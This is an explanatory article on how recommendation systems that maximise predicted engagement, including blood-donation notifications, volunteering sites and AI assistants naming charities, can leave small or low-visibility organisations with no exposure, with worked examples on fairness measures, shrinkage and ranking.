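# Efficiency and equity in targeted recommendation: how maximising predicted engagement leaves low-visibility organisations unserved

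## The allocation problem: users, recipients and a limited number of recommendations

Targeted recommendation means choosing which of many options to show each user of a website or app. Shops and streaming services recommend products and songs, while donation sites choose which charities a donor sees first and volunteering sites choose which openings go at the top of the page. They all use the same basic method, which is to predict how likely the person is to respond to each option and show the one with the highest prediction. This tends to produce many responses, but it can leave some organisations with none. Researchers describe this as a conflict between efficiency and equity.

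Facebook's blood donation tool is a well-documented case. People who sign up agree to receive notifications about nearby places that need donors, such as hospitals and blood banks. More than 100 million people had signed up by 2021 (Jin, 2021, *Over 100 Million People Have Signed Up for Local Blood Donation Notifications*). *Matching Algorithms for Blood Donation* (McElfresh, Kroer and colleagues, 2021) simulated the tool with data from 12 large cities, each with around 1,000 registered donors and 100 places to give blood. In the simulation, the platform notifies each donor about one place every 14 days, so it needs a rule for choosing among the hundred or so available.

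### Users, recipients and edges

The *user* is the person who sees a recommendation, here the donor. The *recipient* is the organisation that gains if the user responds, here the hospital or blood bank. An *edge* is one possible pairing of a user with a recipient. McElfresh and colleagues drew an edge wherever donor and recipient were within 15 km of each other, which gave each city roughly 100,000 edges. Together, the users, recipients and edges form a bipartite graph, meaning that every edge joins a user to a recipient.

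The platform can use only a small part of these edges because it has a limited *budget* of recommendations. In the blood donation case, the limit applies only to users. Health rules typically require donors to wait eight weeks or more between donations, and too many messages tire people, so each donor gets one notification a fortnight. The platform may send any number of donors to the same hospital, so one popular recipient can receive every recommendation.

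On a web page the budget consists of positions in a list, which differ in value. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, use a common formula that gives position *r* a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so the first position counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the third as 0.5. A recipient's *exposure* is the sum of these weights over all the users who see it. Dunckelman and Pfeifer, in *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, argue that AI is narrowing the routes by which donors find nonprofits. This may be shrinking the budget, since an assistant might give a handful of names where a search engine used to return pages of links.

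Each edge has a *predicted response*, the estimated chance that recommending it leads to whatever the platform counts as success. Facebook cannot see whether anyone gives blood, so McElfresh and colleagues counted actions inside the app that point towards a donation, such as setting a reminder or calling the blood bank. Between 3% and 4% of notifications led to such an action. Most of their model's predictions were between 0 and 10%.

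A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that turns predictions and budget into recommendations. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) describes a policy as a table of probabilities, one for each edge, which add up to 1 for each user. A real platform also has to decide as it goes along, because blood drives open and close and donors turn up at different times. *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024) therefore treats blood donation as an online problem, in which the platform handles each donor on arrival without knowing who will come next.

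### The engagement objective

Write *w*ᵤᵥ for the predicted response on the edge between user *u* and recipient *v*. Let *x*ᵤᵥ be 1 if the platform recommends that edge and 0 if it does not. A platform that wants as many responses as possible then solves

$$\max_x \sum_{(u,v)} w_{uv}\,x_{uv} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{v} x_{uv} \le 1 \ \text{ for every user } u.$$

The problem is to choose the edges that maximise the sum of their predicted responses, called the engagement objective, with at most one recommendation per user. For a site that shows five organisations at a time, the right-hand side of the constraint would be 5.

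This problem is very easy to solve because recipients have no upper limit on recommendations. A recommendation to one user takes nothing away from any other, so the platform can deal with users one at a time. For each user, it picks the available recipient with the highest predicted response. McElfresh and colleagues call this policy Max and prove that no other policy yields a higher expected total, given the predictions. They compare it with Rand, which picks one of the user's available recipients at random and resembles what Facebook was already doing.

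In this literature, *efficiency* means the total outcome over all recipients, usually the number of responses. By that standard, Max did better than Rand in a live test on Facebook in late 2019. Among donors with at least two recipients to choose from, 3.9% of notifications under Max led to action, against 3.7% under Rand. The difference is small, but McElfresh and colleagues estimate that across everyone registered with the tool, it amounts to around 100,000 more people taking a step towards giving blood.

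The objective adds up responses regardless of which recipient gets them, so fifty responses at one hospital count the same as one response at each of fifty hospitals. The live test could not measure how recipients fared, but the simulations could. In at least 10 of the 12 cities, Max left some recipients without a single notification over 60 simulated days.

Conversely, the distribution can change while the total stays the same. Giving Compass, a platform that helps donors find nonprofits, compared donors who used its search tool with donors who did not. Giving Compass' *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive* reports that the two groups' giving rates and amounts were almost identical, but that they gave to different organisations. Although this is the platform's account of its own product, it illustrates how a change that matters greatly to recipients can leave the efficiency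 figure unchanged.

### Four meanings of equity

*Equity* concerns how fairly outcomes are spread over recipients, but people may disagree about what is fair. Kiva, a nonprofit site through which 2.1 million lenders have supported small loans, has worked on fair recommendation for years. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), by a team that works with Kiva, lists the different ways Kiva's stakeholders interpret fairness as one reason fair recommendation is so hard to design. Four interpretations recur in the research.

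The simplest measure is *coverage*, the number of recipients served over a stated period. VolunteerMatch, a volunteering site, used such a measure, which *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* defines as the weekly number of opportunities with at least one connection to a volunteer. Coverage is easy to count and to explain to a board, but it is crude because a recipient with one response counts as much as one with fifty.

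A second approach looks only at *the position of the worst-off recipient*. Greenwood and colleagues measure each recipient's result against the most it could possibly have received:

$$I_v = \frac{\sum_u \rho_{uv}\,w_{uv}}{\sum_u w_{uv}}$$

Here ρᵤᵥ is the probability that the policy recommends *v* to *u*. The numerator is the response that *v* can expect, and the denominator is what it could expect if the platform recommended it to everybody. The equity of the policy is the lowest *I*ᵥ of any recipient. Without the division, a recipient that hardly anyone responds to would need nearly all the recommendations to match the rest. A policy scores zero whether it leaves out one recipient or half of them. Leaving out about half is realistic. Greenwood and colleagues built a trial recommender for research papers on the preprint site arXiv, with as many readers as papers. When it showed each reader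 the best match, more than 47% of papers on average had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any reader.

Neither of these measures takes any account of how much a recipient needs. A food pantry that serves a whole district arguably ought to get more than a pantry that serves one street, which leads to the third meaning, *shares proportional to need*. The formal version in McElfresh and colleagues gives each recipient a score *m*ᵥ and divides the total predicted response it receives, *Y*ᵥ, by that score. A policy is γ-proportional, for some γ between 0 and 1, if

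$$\gamma\,\frac{Y_{v'}}{m_{v'}} \le \frac{Y_v}{m_v} \quad \text{for every pair of recipients } v, v'.$$

At γ = 1, each recipient's share is exactly proportional to its score. At γ = 0.5, each recipient's share relative to its score is at least half that of any other recipient.

The outcome then depends on the scores. McElfresh and colleagues set *m*ᵥ to what the recipient would receive under random notification. This is convenient but a poor measure of need, because a hospital with few registered donors nearby gets a low score however short of blood it is. They say that this is only one choice and that stakeholders should define fairness in practice. Better scores can be hard to produce. Food Rescue Hero, whose software helps charities pass surplus food to nonprofits, wanted to include local food insecurity in its rankings. It explains in *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* that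 food insecurity is not measured consistently across the areas where its partners work, so using the existing figures would have made the tool work unevenly across its network.

Proportional measures also need to be paired with a measure of the total, because a platform can satisfy them while serving few people or none. A platform that sends no recommendations satisfies the inequality above, since every *Y*ᵥ is zero. Xu and Xu (2021), in *Equity Promotion in Online Resource Allocation*, point out a similar problem with measuring each group's share of the people served. They note that an agency could get a perfect score by serving a few people in the right proportions and leaving most of its supplies unused.

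The fourth meaning is *parity between groups*, such as rural and urban hospitals or large and small charities. Li and colleagues warn that a platform can reach parity between groups while concentrating exposure on a few members of each. For example, a comparison between groups would not reveal a problem if rural hospitals got their full share of exposure but one hospital received all of it.

An allocator must also choose which quantity to equalise across groups. Xu and Xu note that earlier work on agencies distributing scarce goods, such as vaccines, compared the fraction of each group's requests that the agency met. Suppose an agency has 50 doses and receives 90 requests from a group that makes up 70% of the population and 10 from a group that makes up the other 30%. Meeting half of each group's requests satisfies that standard, but the smaller group gets only 5 doses, or 10% of the supply.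 The allocation preserves the effect of whatever kept people in that group from asking. Xu and Xu therefore set a target share for each group in advance and measure how far the agency falls short of it. As motivation, they cite figures from New Jersey in early 2021, when about 15% of the state's population was Black but only 3% of the people vaccinated were.

### Exclusion without intent

Max can leave an organisation out even if nobody intends to. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of a city where predicted responses are high for central hospitals and close to zero for rural ones. Under Max, the platform would never recommend a rural hospital to any donor. It makes a sensible choice for each donor separately, but all of those choices favour central hospitals. Even a small gap in predicted responses can have this effect, because a recipient that comes a close second for every user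 gets no more recommendations than one that comes last.

McElfresh and colleagues say that rural hospitals and small donation centres with a limited web presence are likely to lose out, and expect that these places already have trouble recruiting donors. They also worry that recipients that get nothing from a platform may leave it, which would give donors fewer places to choose from.

The same thing happens when the aim is to avoid waste. Feeding America, a network of food banks in the United States, runs a system that offers unexpected food donations to one local agency after another. According to Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits*, the system ended up making more offers to the agencies that were more likely to accept, although Feeding America wanted a fair distribution. Smaller agencies had low acceptance rates because they often passed on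 food they wanted when nobody was free to check the system in time or they could not collect it.

Allocation can be uneven even without an algorithm. Food Rescue Hero describes dispatchers who, on a busy day, send a donation to the first nonprofit that answers the phone or to the one that always says yes, which favours organisations with someone available to take the call.

### A running example

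A hypothetical site has 1,000 recommendations to give out each week and ten organisations, A to J, to recommend. When the site recommends A, 5.0% of users respond. For B the rate is 4.8%, for C 4.6%, and so on in steps of 0.2 points down to 3.2% for J. We assume for now that the site's estimates of these rates are exact, that the rates are the same for all users, and that they don't change with how often the site recommends an organisation.

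Maximising engagement gives all 1,000 recommendations to A, because A has the highest rate for every user. The site can then expect 1,000 × 5.0% = 50 responses a week, the highest expected total under any policy. The other nine organisations, B to J, get no recommendations, even though B's rate is only 0.2 percentage points below A's.

If the site splits its recommendations equally, each of the ten organisations gets 100. A can then expect 5.0 responses, B 4.8 and J 3.2, with a total of 41 across all ten. All ten are served, in the sense that each gets exposure every week. Responses also depend on chance, so with 100 recommendations and a 3.2% response rate, J would still get no responses in about one week out of 26.

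## Why organisations with a weak online presence get low predictions

In the running example, the site had every organisation's exact response rate. A real site has to estimate each rate from web content and past responses, and a small organisation may have little of either. Its predicted rate can then be low even if users would respond to it as readily as to a famous charity.

### Three causes of the same low score

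A hypothetical volunteering site counts a recommendation as a success when a user signs up for an opening and the organisation confirms the place within a week. On average, 3% of the site's recommendations succeed, and the best organisations reach 5%. A museum, a legal advice clinic and an animal shelter each have a predicted success rate of 3%, so a policy that maximises successes passes over all three.

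| Recipient | Recommendations so far | Sign-ups | Confirmed within a week | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 3% |
| Legal advice clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Animal shelter | 10,000 | 600 | 300 | 3% |

The museum's low score is accurate, because users respond to the museum less than to the best recipients. Recommending it to everyone would lower the site's total responses. The museum could change what it offers, or the site could look for the minority of users who like museums. If neither works, the site has to decide whether recommending the museum is worth the lost responses.

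The clinic has only just joined, so the site has no data on it and has given it the average rate. Its true rate might be 1% or 8%. The site can improve its estimate by recommending the clinic a few hundred times or by asking it for a better description. If the rate is 8%, recommending the clinic raises total engagement, so efficiency and equity don't conflict.

The shelter appeals to users twice as much as the museum does, but its one organiser reads messages only every other Sunday, and half of the sign-ups lapse. Its predicted response is the product of two probabilities:

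$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{user signs up}) \times P(\text{recipient confirms in time} \mid \text{sign-up}) = 6\% \times 50\% = 3\%.$$

A longer deadline or confirmation by text message would help the organiser more than extra recommendations, which would add messages they could miss. The same might be true for the small food agencies that miss offers because nobody is free to check the system.

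The site can tell these cases apart if it logs each stage separately. A model trained only on final successes cannot distinguish them, because the museum and the shelter both have 300 successes in 10,000 recommendations. If the site ranked organisations by sign-ups instead, the shelter would score 6%, rise to the top and receive far more volunteers than it could answer.

Small charities probably get some of their low scores for reasons other than a lack of donor interest. In a 2024 study by Giving Compass, 69% of donors said they preferred to support local nonprofits, but more than half had made their latest donation to a national one. Some of these donors may not have found a local nonprofit. Others may have trusted the national one more when giving money, and people can state a preference in a survey without having to give any. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that donors have trouble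 finding local nonprofits.

### Thin pages and short records

Recommenders use the content of a recipient's page (content-based filtering) and earlier users' responses to it (collaborative filtering). Many sites combine the two.

Content-based filtering turns a page into features, such as the cause, the town, the kind of help wanted and the words in the description, and compares them with the site's data about the user. A feature that is missing from the page cannot produce a match. A food bank whose address appears only inside a picture may not match a user who wants to volunteer nearby. This mistake is common enough that Cravens, in *Ensure AI Agents Can Find Your Nonprofit*, advises organisations to write their full name, city and state in the text of several pages. Other information exists, but in formats that are hard for software to use. Uchida (2025), in *How will AI tools affect online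 giving?*, reports that many nonprofits keep their stories and results in PDF files, and Giving Compass adds that much of the evidence about impact is in annual reports and tax filings.

Collaborative filtering needs no description of the recipient. In a common version, the model gives every user and every recipient a list of numbers, and predicts a high response where the two lists fit together well. It learns the numbers from logged responses. If people who helped at one shelter also tended to help at another, the two shelters end up with similar lists. Without logged responses, the model cannot learn a recipient's numbers. This *cold start* problem affects every new recipient, but an unpopular one can still have it after months on the site, because a handful of responses is too few to show which users it suits.

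The standard answer to cold start is to predict from an item's content until enough responses come in. This works well for a new film, which has a director, a cast and a synopsis. An organisation with two sentences on its page has neither a record of responses nor enough description to make up for it, so the method works badly there.

Many models also use past popularity as a feature, such as page views, followers or earlier sign-ups. Popularity helps predict responses because organisations that many people chose before are often well liked. But it also reflects how often people had the chance to choose them. A clinic may have no sign-ups because no one liked it or because no one saw it, but the feature has the same value in both cases, so the model lowers its prediction either way.

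Popular recipients can influence a model more than others even if popularity is not one of its features. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model updates more often on items with more interactions, so what it learns about popular items settles sooner and disproportionately influences the rest.

### Shrinkage towards the average

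Suppose a recipient does have a short record. The obvious estimate of its response rate is the number of responses divided by the number of recommendations, but with small numbers this estimate swings wildly. One lucky response in five recommendations would give 20%. Statisticians therefore use *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate towards an average, and pulls harder when there is less data. A simple version is

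$$\hat{w} = \frac{s + km}{n + k},$$

where *s* is the number of responses in *n* recommendations. The *prior mean* *m* is the rate the site expects before it has any data on the recipient. The *prior weight* *k* sets how firmly it holds to that expectation. The formula works as if the site had already made *k* extra recommendations and got responses at rate *m*.

Consider a small charity outside the ten in the running example. It has had 6 responses in 100 recommendations, the prior mean is 3% and the prior weight is 200. Then

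$$\hat{w} = \frac{6 + 200 \times 0.03}{100 + 200} = \frac{12}{300} = 4.0\%.$$

The charity's own record of 6% counts for one third of the estimate and the average of 3% for two thirds, which gives 4%. On its raw record, the charity would rank above organisation A, which has a rate of 5.0%. After shrinkage it ties with F, and a site that maximises predicted responses gives it no recommendations.

Shrinkage helps keep charities with lucky records out of a site's top positions, although it may look unfair. A charity with a true response rate of 3% will get six or more responses in 100 recommendations about 8% of the time. If a site recommended 1,000 such charities 100 times each, around 80 would appear to have a rate of 6% or more, and ranking by raw records would put them at the top. Shrinkage also raises some estimates, so a charity with no responses in 100 recommendations gets an estimate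 of 2.0% instead of zero.

The harm comes from ranking recipients by the estimate alone, which ignores how uncertain the estimate is. A figure of 4.0% for F might rest on many thousands of recommendations, whereas the small charity's 4.0% rests on 100. If true rates follow the beta distribution that the formula implies, there is nearly a one in five chance that the charity's true rate is above 5.0%. If the charity kept getting responses from 6% of users, it would need more than 400 recommendations in total to overtake A.

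The result also depends on the prior weight, *k*. Setting *k* = 200 means assuming that true rates typically lie within about 1.2 percentage points of the average. If the rates for the site's recipients differ more than that, *k* should be smaller. At *k* = 50, the charity's estimate is 5.0%, the same as A's.

The choice of *m* matters just as much, and a thin page can lower it. The charity's record is the same in each of the following cases. Suppose food pantries on this site average 5%. If the charity's page makes clear that it is a food pantry, the site can use 5% as the prior mean, and the estimate becomes (6 + 10)/300 = 5.3%, higher than A's. If the page is too vague for the site to classify, the prior mean is the general 3%. If the site uses popularity as a feature and has learned a prior mean of 2% for recipients with few past responses, the estimate falls to (6 + 4)/300 = 3.3%.

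Machine-learning models often shrink estimates without anyone writing down this formula. Engineers usually add a penalty on large numbers to stop a model from fitting noise. In the simplest case, the model predicts *m* + *b* for a recipient, where *b* is the recipient's own adjustment, and chooses *b* to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - m - b)^2 + k b^2,$$

with *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if recommendation *i* led to a response and 0 if it did not. The solution is *b* = (*s* − *nm*)/(*n* + *k*). Adding *m* to this gives exactly the shrinkage formula above, so the strength of the penalty plays the part of the prior weight. An engineer may choose that strength because it gives the best average accuracy over all recommendations, most of which concern recipients with long records.

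### How an AI assistant arrives at a few names

When someone asks ChatGPT or Gemini where to give or volunteer, the answer usually names a few organisations. These assistants run on language models and don't need a log of how users responded to each charity. But the names come from text, so organisations with a weak online presence are still at a disadvantage.

Some of the names a language model recommends come from the text on which developers trained it. The model learns to predict the next word, so it gives a high probability to names that often followed phrases like "charities to support" in that text. Developers then train it further to give helpful answers, but this does not supply facts about an organisation that the text hardly mentions. The model is unlikely to mention a neighbourhood clinic that appears on two web pages unless the user names it.

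Other names come from pages that the assistant retrieves while answering. It turns the question into one or more web searches, adds text from some of the results to the model's input, and writes an answer based on that text. A single retrieved page that mentions an obscure organisation may be enough for the assistant to name it. But the search step has its own ranking. *Improving Nonprofit Visibility in AI Responses*, from Penn State Extension, explains that search engines and language models use similar techniques to decide which websites are most useful, including keyword analysis and concept matching. Yet Cravens notes that a group can rank well in a search for something like volunteering in Louisville, Kentucky, and barely appear in AI-generated answers.

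If an organisation has few web pages of its own, other sites may take its place in an assistant's answers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as impostors of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Smaller brands seemed the most likely to lose their place to such sites. This is one company's test of shopping questions, so the percentages don't apply to charities, but a small charity with little on its website might have a similar problem with impostors.

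Dunckelman and Pfeifer describe how a donor chose a charity before assistants. A woman who wants to save children's lives types her question into a search engine and gets a long list of links. She might spend an hour reading charity ratings and annual reports, comparing local and global options and weighing her values against the evidence. They concede that this was an imperfect way to choose, but the donor could see that there were many options and read what different evaluators thought of them. When an assistant answers with three names, it has already made most of the selection, often without giving its criteria or listing the organisations it left out.

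The position weights introduced earlier give a rough idea of how much exposure organisations lose when an assistant replaces a page of ten links with the top three names. The other seven organisations go from 53% of the total weight to none. The real loss is probably smaller, because few people read to the bottom of a page, and an assistant may give different names when someone else asks the same question. Users can also ask for more names, or for local ones.

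So far, few donors seem to choose this way. Give.org surveyed more than 1,500 US adults in December 2025 for its *2026 Donor Trust Report*. Of the 59% who usually look for information before giving, 7% named AI summaries as an influence, or about 4% of everyone surveyed. By comparison, 54% of these information-seekers named the charity's own website and 35% named general web searches. The share naming AI summaries was 12% among information-seekers aged 18 to 20 and zero among those aged 80 and over.

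Uchida reports a similar figure from Blue State, an agency that works with nonprofits. It found that 4.5% of 1,728 donors used AI to find and research causes. On the 24 nonprofit websites that Blue State studied, 2% of visits between January and October 2025 came from AI tools, and those visitors donated at about one-eighth of the average rate.

These numbers may understate the influence of AI. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links, and people who read it may well report this as a web search. Visits from ordinary search results to the same 24 websites fell by 35% in a year, which Blue State attributes largely to these summaries and to AI assistants. Use of AI tools is also growing quickly, and the 2% of visits that came from them was a 1,000% increase on the previous year.

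### Popularity bias in language models

Researchers use *popularity bias* for a tendency to choose well-known options beyond what their merits justify. Measuring it is hard when nobody agrees on the right answer, as with the best charity, so *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that have one. The study covers 22 models and gives each option a popularity score between 0 and 1, based on Wikipedia. One of its measures is the popularity gap,

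$$\text{PopGap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Pop}(\hat{o}) - \text{Pop}(o^*)\right],$$

where *ô* is the option the model picks and *o*\* is the correct one. If a model picks an option with a popularity of 0.8 when the correct one has 0.5, that question contributes 0.3. A correct answer contributes zero. A positive average therefore means that the model's mistakes lean towards better-known options.

The study found that models tend to pick popular options over correct but less popular ones. An option's Wikipedia popularity also correlated with how familiar it was to the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. The size of the bias depended heavily on the questions. It was strongest in a set called Popular Trap, and the correlation between popularity and correctness changed sign in a set called Reverse Control. A positive popularity gap between the chosen and correct options is not always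 evidence of bias, because if every wrong option is better known than the right one, any mistake will produce a positive gap, even if the model guesses at random.

A likely source of the bias is the training text. Most companies keep theirs secret, but the text used to train OLMo, an open language model, is public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used that text to measure how much the model had encountered different names, then compared this exposure with the model's judgements of how popular the names were. The judgements matched exposure more closely than they matched popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the researchers asked the model to compare two names at a time. The effect was strongest in larger models and also held for obscure names, for which Wikipedia is a poor guide to popularity. The study explains where a preference for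 famous names could come from, but it doesn't show that assistants act on it, because judging that a charity is well known is different from recommending it.

Evidence on popularity bias in recommendations made by language models is mixed. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared the models' errors on items that appeared more often than average in the data with their errors on items that appeared less often, and concluded that the bias persists. However, *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which recommenders based on language models showed less popularity bias than traditional ones, and careful prompting reduced it further.

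Both findings can be true, because the systems they compare use different information. A traditional recommender relies on a site's logs and can do little with an item that has no responses. A language model can read the item's description, so it may rate a new charity with a clear page quite well if the site supplies that page as one of the candidates. An assistant that answers an open question about where to give has no list of candidates and has to produce the names itself, so how often a name appears on the web matters much more.

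The most direct test with charities is small. *Answer engine optimisation* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the answers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave to six questions in January 2026. Its two writers scored the answers from 1 to 5 by how closely they agreed with evidence-based charity recommendations. A question about the best charities in the world scored 4.3 on average, mainly because the assistants consistently mentioned GiveWell, which evaluates charities by cost-effectiveness. A question about the best non-profits in Africa scored only 2.2. All three assistants gave long lists of the continent's largest organisations, and Gemini and Grok treated "best" as meaning "largest". A question about helping animals scored lowest, at 1.3, with answers that hardly mentioned farmed animals.

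This one-hour exercise used subjective scores and measured agreement with one school of thought about giving, so it cannot show how often assistants leave out small charities. But when the writers asked why farmed animals had received so little attention, all three assistants gave a well-sourced account of the problem. The models had access to the information but did not use it to answer the first question. An assistant can therefore leave an organisation out of an answer even if it could describe that organisation accurately when asked.

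ChatGPT also based most of its answer about Africa on a single retrieved source that matched the wording of the question, and most of its answer about impactful charities on a single website of doubtful quality. The writers suspected that clear headings and a plain-English web address had helped that site. If one page can determine an answer, which charities ChatGPT names may depend less on their fame than on who happened to write a page with the right title.

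### Whether nonprofits can fix this cheaply

In October 2026, Chernicky (2026), in *Nonprofit Leaders*, told readers of the online magazine Blue Avocado that showing up in AI search results is simpler than they have heard, and that they probably already have most of what they need. Two days later, Dunckelman and Pfeifer drew a very different lesson in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, presenting donors' narrowing routes to nonprofits as a problem the whole social sector must act on.

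The case for simple fixes is strongest where the problem is missing content. It takes an afternoon to move a result from a PDF to a web page, add the name of the town, or answer common questions in the words users would type. Uchida quotes a strategist at Blue State who thinks such changes can make a large difference for smaller organisations. The Africa answer supports this, since a page that matched the question was enough to shape what ChatGPT wrote. But neither Uchida nor Cravens reports a trial comparing how often assistants named nonprofits that made the changes with how often they named those that did not. Blue State also has a commercial interest in the matter.

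Other parts of the problem take more than an afternoon to fix. A charity can rewrite its own website but has little control over how often other people write about it. Cravens says that AI tools rely heavily on Wikipedia, and that getting onto Wikipedia is much harder than getting onto any other platform. She also recommends updating the website and Facebook regularly, posting on local Reddit forums and checking AI answers at least twice a year. She observes that at most nonprofits, one person is the marketing director, the social media manager and the website manager. An organisation like the shelter, which already struggles to answer volunteers, lacks the staff time even for the easier fixes.

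Better websites would not by themselves increase the number of organisations an assistant recommends. An assistant that names three food banks will still name about three after every food bank in the city has improved its website. The first to improve may gain a place, but another food bank will lose one. If they all improve, the assistant could still make better choices, because it would have more to go on than how well known each one is.

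Another approach is to change the tool donors search with. *Using AI to Redirect Donor Support to Smaller Organizations* (Alegria and Barnett, 2026) describes the experiment in which Giving Compass found that donors gave similar amounts but to different organisations. In autumn 2024, 291 donors in the United States each received $50 to give to a nonprofit they had never supported. They were randomly assigned to search with either the Giving Compass platform, which uses AI, or their usual online tools. According to Giving Compass, donors on the platform were 79% more likely to give to a nonprofit in their own city, and the nonprofits they chose had roughly a fifth of the net assets of those the other donors chose.

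The recipients had done nothing to bring this about. The platform drew on millions of tax filings and on expert-reviewed content, so a small nonprofit could appear in the results without a polished website. It also showed donors short prompts encouraging them to consider local organisations. The experiment does not separate the effect of the data from that of the prompts. It also does not compare the platform with AI assistants, because donors in the other group could use any tool they liked. Alegria is head of research at Giving Compass. But the experiment gives good reason to think that the choice of data and prompts can move donations towards smaller organisations.

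General-purpose assistants could draw on similar data if someone made it available to them. The Gates Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Accelerate Charitable Giving* invites proposals for open standards and data pipelines that would let AI systems use charity data, and for training models to recognise social impact better. Dunckelman, who works for the foundation, says in *Balancing innovation and trust* that the sector has long struggled to obtain good, comparable data.

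Existing records contain mistakes too. The NonProfit Times' *NPT's Executive Session* (2026) reports that the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which assesses charities against accountability standards, keeps finding errors in charities' financial statements, including wrongly calculated costs. A shared database would pass such errors on to every assistant that used it. The database would still help a charity like the legal advice clinic, whose main problem is that no one has any information about it, but the shelter would first need someone to answer its messages.

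## How ranking and retraining turn a low prediction into no exposure

If exposure were proportional to predicted response, organisation J in the running example would get 78 of the site's 1,000 weekly recommendations and organisation A would get 122. A site that maximises engagement gives all 1,000 to A. Both rules use the same predictions, 3.2% for J and 5.0% for A, but under the second a modest gap leaves J with no exposure. Retraining can then make the exclusion permanent, because J produces no data that could correct its score.

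### Why the highest score takes the whole budget

The site's expected total is

$$\sum_v w_v n_v, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_v n_v = 1000.$$

Here *n*ᵥ is the number of recommendations that recipient *v* gets and *w*ᵥ is its predicted response. Moving one recommendation from A to B changes the total by 0.048 − 0.050 = −0.002 responses. Each further move lowers the total by the same amount because the objective is linear, meaning that each term is a fixed rate multiplied by a number of recommendations. The maximum is therefore a *corner solution*, an allocation that gives every recommendation to one recipient. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest predicted response, where every split between the tied recipients gives the same total.

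A small change in one prediction can therefore redirect every recommendation. If B's predicted response rate rises from 4.8% to 5.1%, all 1,000 recommendations move from A to B. Real predictions can easily be wrong by that much. Even if the site had recommended A and B 10,000 times each and ranked them by their observed response rates, B would come out ahead about a quarter of the time by chance.

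A cap on recommendations per recipient moves the cut-off, but recipients below it still get nothing. With a cap of 200, organisations A to E get 200 recommendations each, expected sign-ups fall from 50 to 46, and F gets none. Some recipients have natural limits. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendations of places to visit and notes that a niche museum may have few tickets to sell. Similarly, if A can train only ten volunteers a week, 50 sign-ups are more than it can use, and sending some of those users to B would increase the number who volunteer. The engagement objective does not measure this gain because it counts sign-ups.

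### When every user has a better option

With personalised predictions, different recipients can rank first for different users. This helps some recipients, but one that ranks second for every user still gets no exposure. On another hypothetical site, half of the 1,000 users care most about animals and the other half about the arts, and each user gets one recommendation.

| Recipient | Predicted response, animal lovers | Predicted response, arts lovers | Average | Recommendations |
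|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat rescue | 6% | 1% | 3.5% | 500 |
| Youth theatre | 1% | 6% | 3.5% | 500 |
| Food bank | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If the site had to recommend the same organisation to everyone, it would choose the food bank, which has the highest average. Personalisation raises the expected total from 50 responses to 60 but leaves the food bank with no recommendations. The food bank is still a good choice for every user, so giving it 100 recommendations would lower the expected total by only one response.

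In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with new videos at Google. A system that looks for the best item for each user may never find the best users for an item, because those users may all have something else that scores higher. They suggest also starting from the item and looking for users who suit it.

A large catalogue makes it even harder for a weaker recipient to come first. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models a buyer's benefit from a seller as

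$$(1-\rho)\,q + \rho\,\varphi,$$

where *q* is the quality that all buyers agree on, φ is the personal match between buyer and seller, and ρ is the weight on the match. Sellers whose quality is far enough below a cut-off are almost certain never to be chosen, even by a buyer for whom they are a perfect match. To see why, let ρ be one half. A seller with quality 0.6 and a perfect match of 1 offers 0.8. If there are many sellers with quality 0.8, the buyer can probably find one with a match of at least 0.95, which offers 0.875. The more strong sellers there are, the closer the best match among them gets to perfect.

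### Which titles gain from targeting on Netflix

Personalisation can still spread attention more widely than a list of popular items. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated its effects at Netflix using five weeks of viewing data from about 2 million US users in early 2025. These users could choose from around 7,000 titles. The researchers built a statistical model of what people watch with and without a recommendation, then used it to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one.

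The study measured how concentrated viewing was with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. The index rises towards 1 as viewing concentrates on fewer titles. The figures below are changes relative to Netflix's current system.

| Simulated replacement | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
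| Matrix factorisation, an older form of personalisation | −4% | +37.5% |

The current system produced more viewing and less concentration than the popularity list. A platform that now shows everyone the same popular charities might also gain in efficiency and equity by personalising.

However, the HHI mostly reflects the largest shares. The researchers also calculated the *Gini coefficient*, which compares every pair of titles and runs from 0, when all have equal shares, towards 1, when one title has the entire share. It changed by about 1% or less under each alternative, so there is little sign that personalisation increased the smallest titles' shares.

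Zielnicki and colleagues compared the probability that a user watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the probability that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They attributed 51.3% of the difference to selection, meaning that Netflix recommends titles to people who were more likely to watch them anyway. Another 6.8% was the effect that a recommendation would have on any user. Although this share is small, recommending a title to an average user roughly tripled the chance that they would watch it. The remaining 41.9% came from targeting, because the users Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would.

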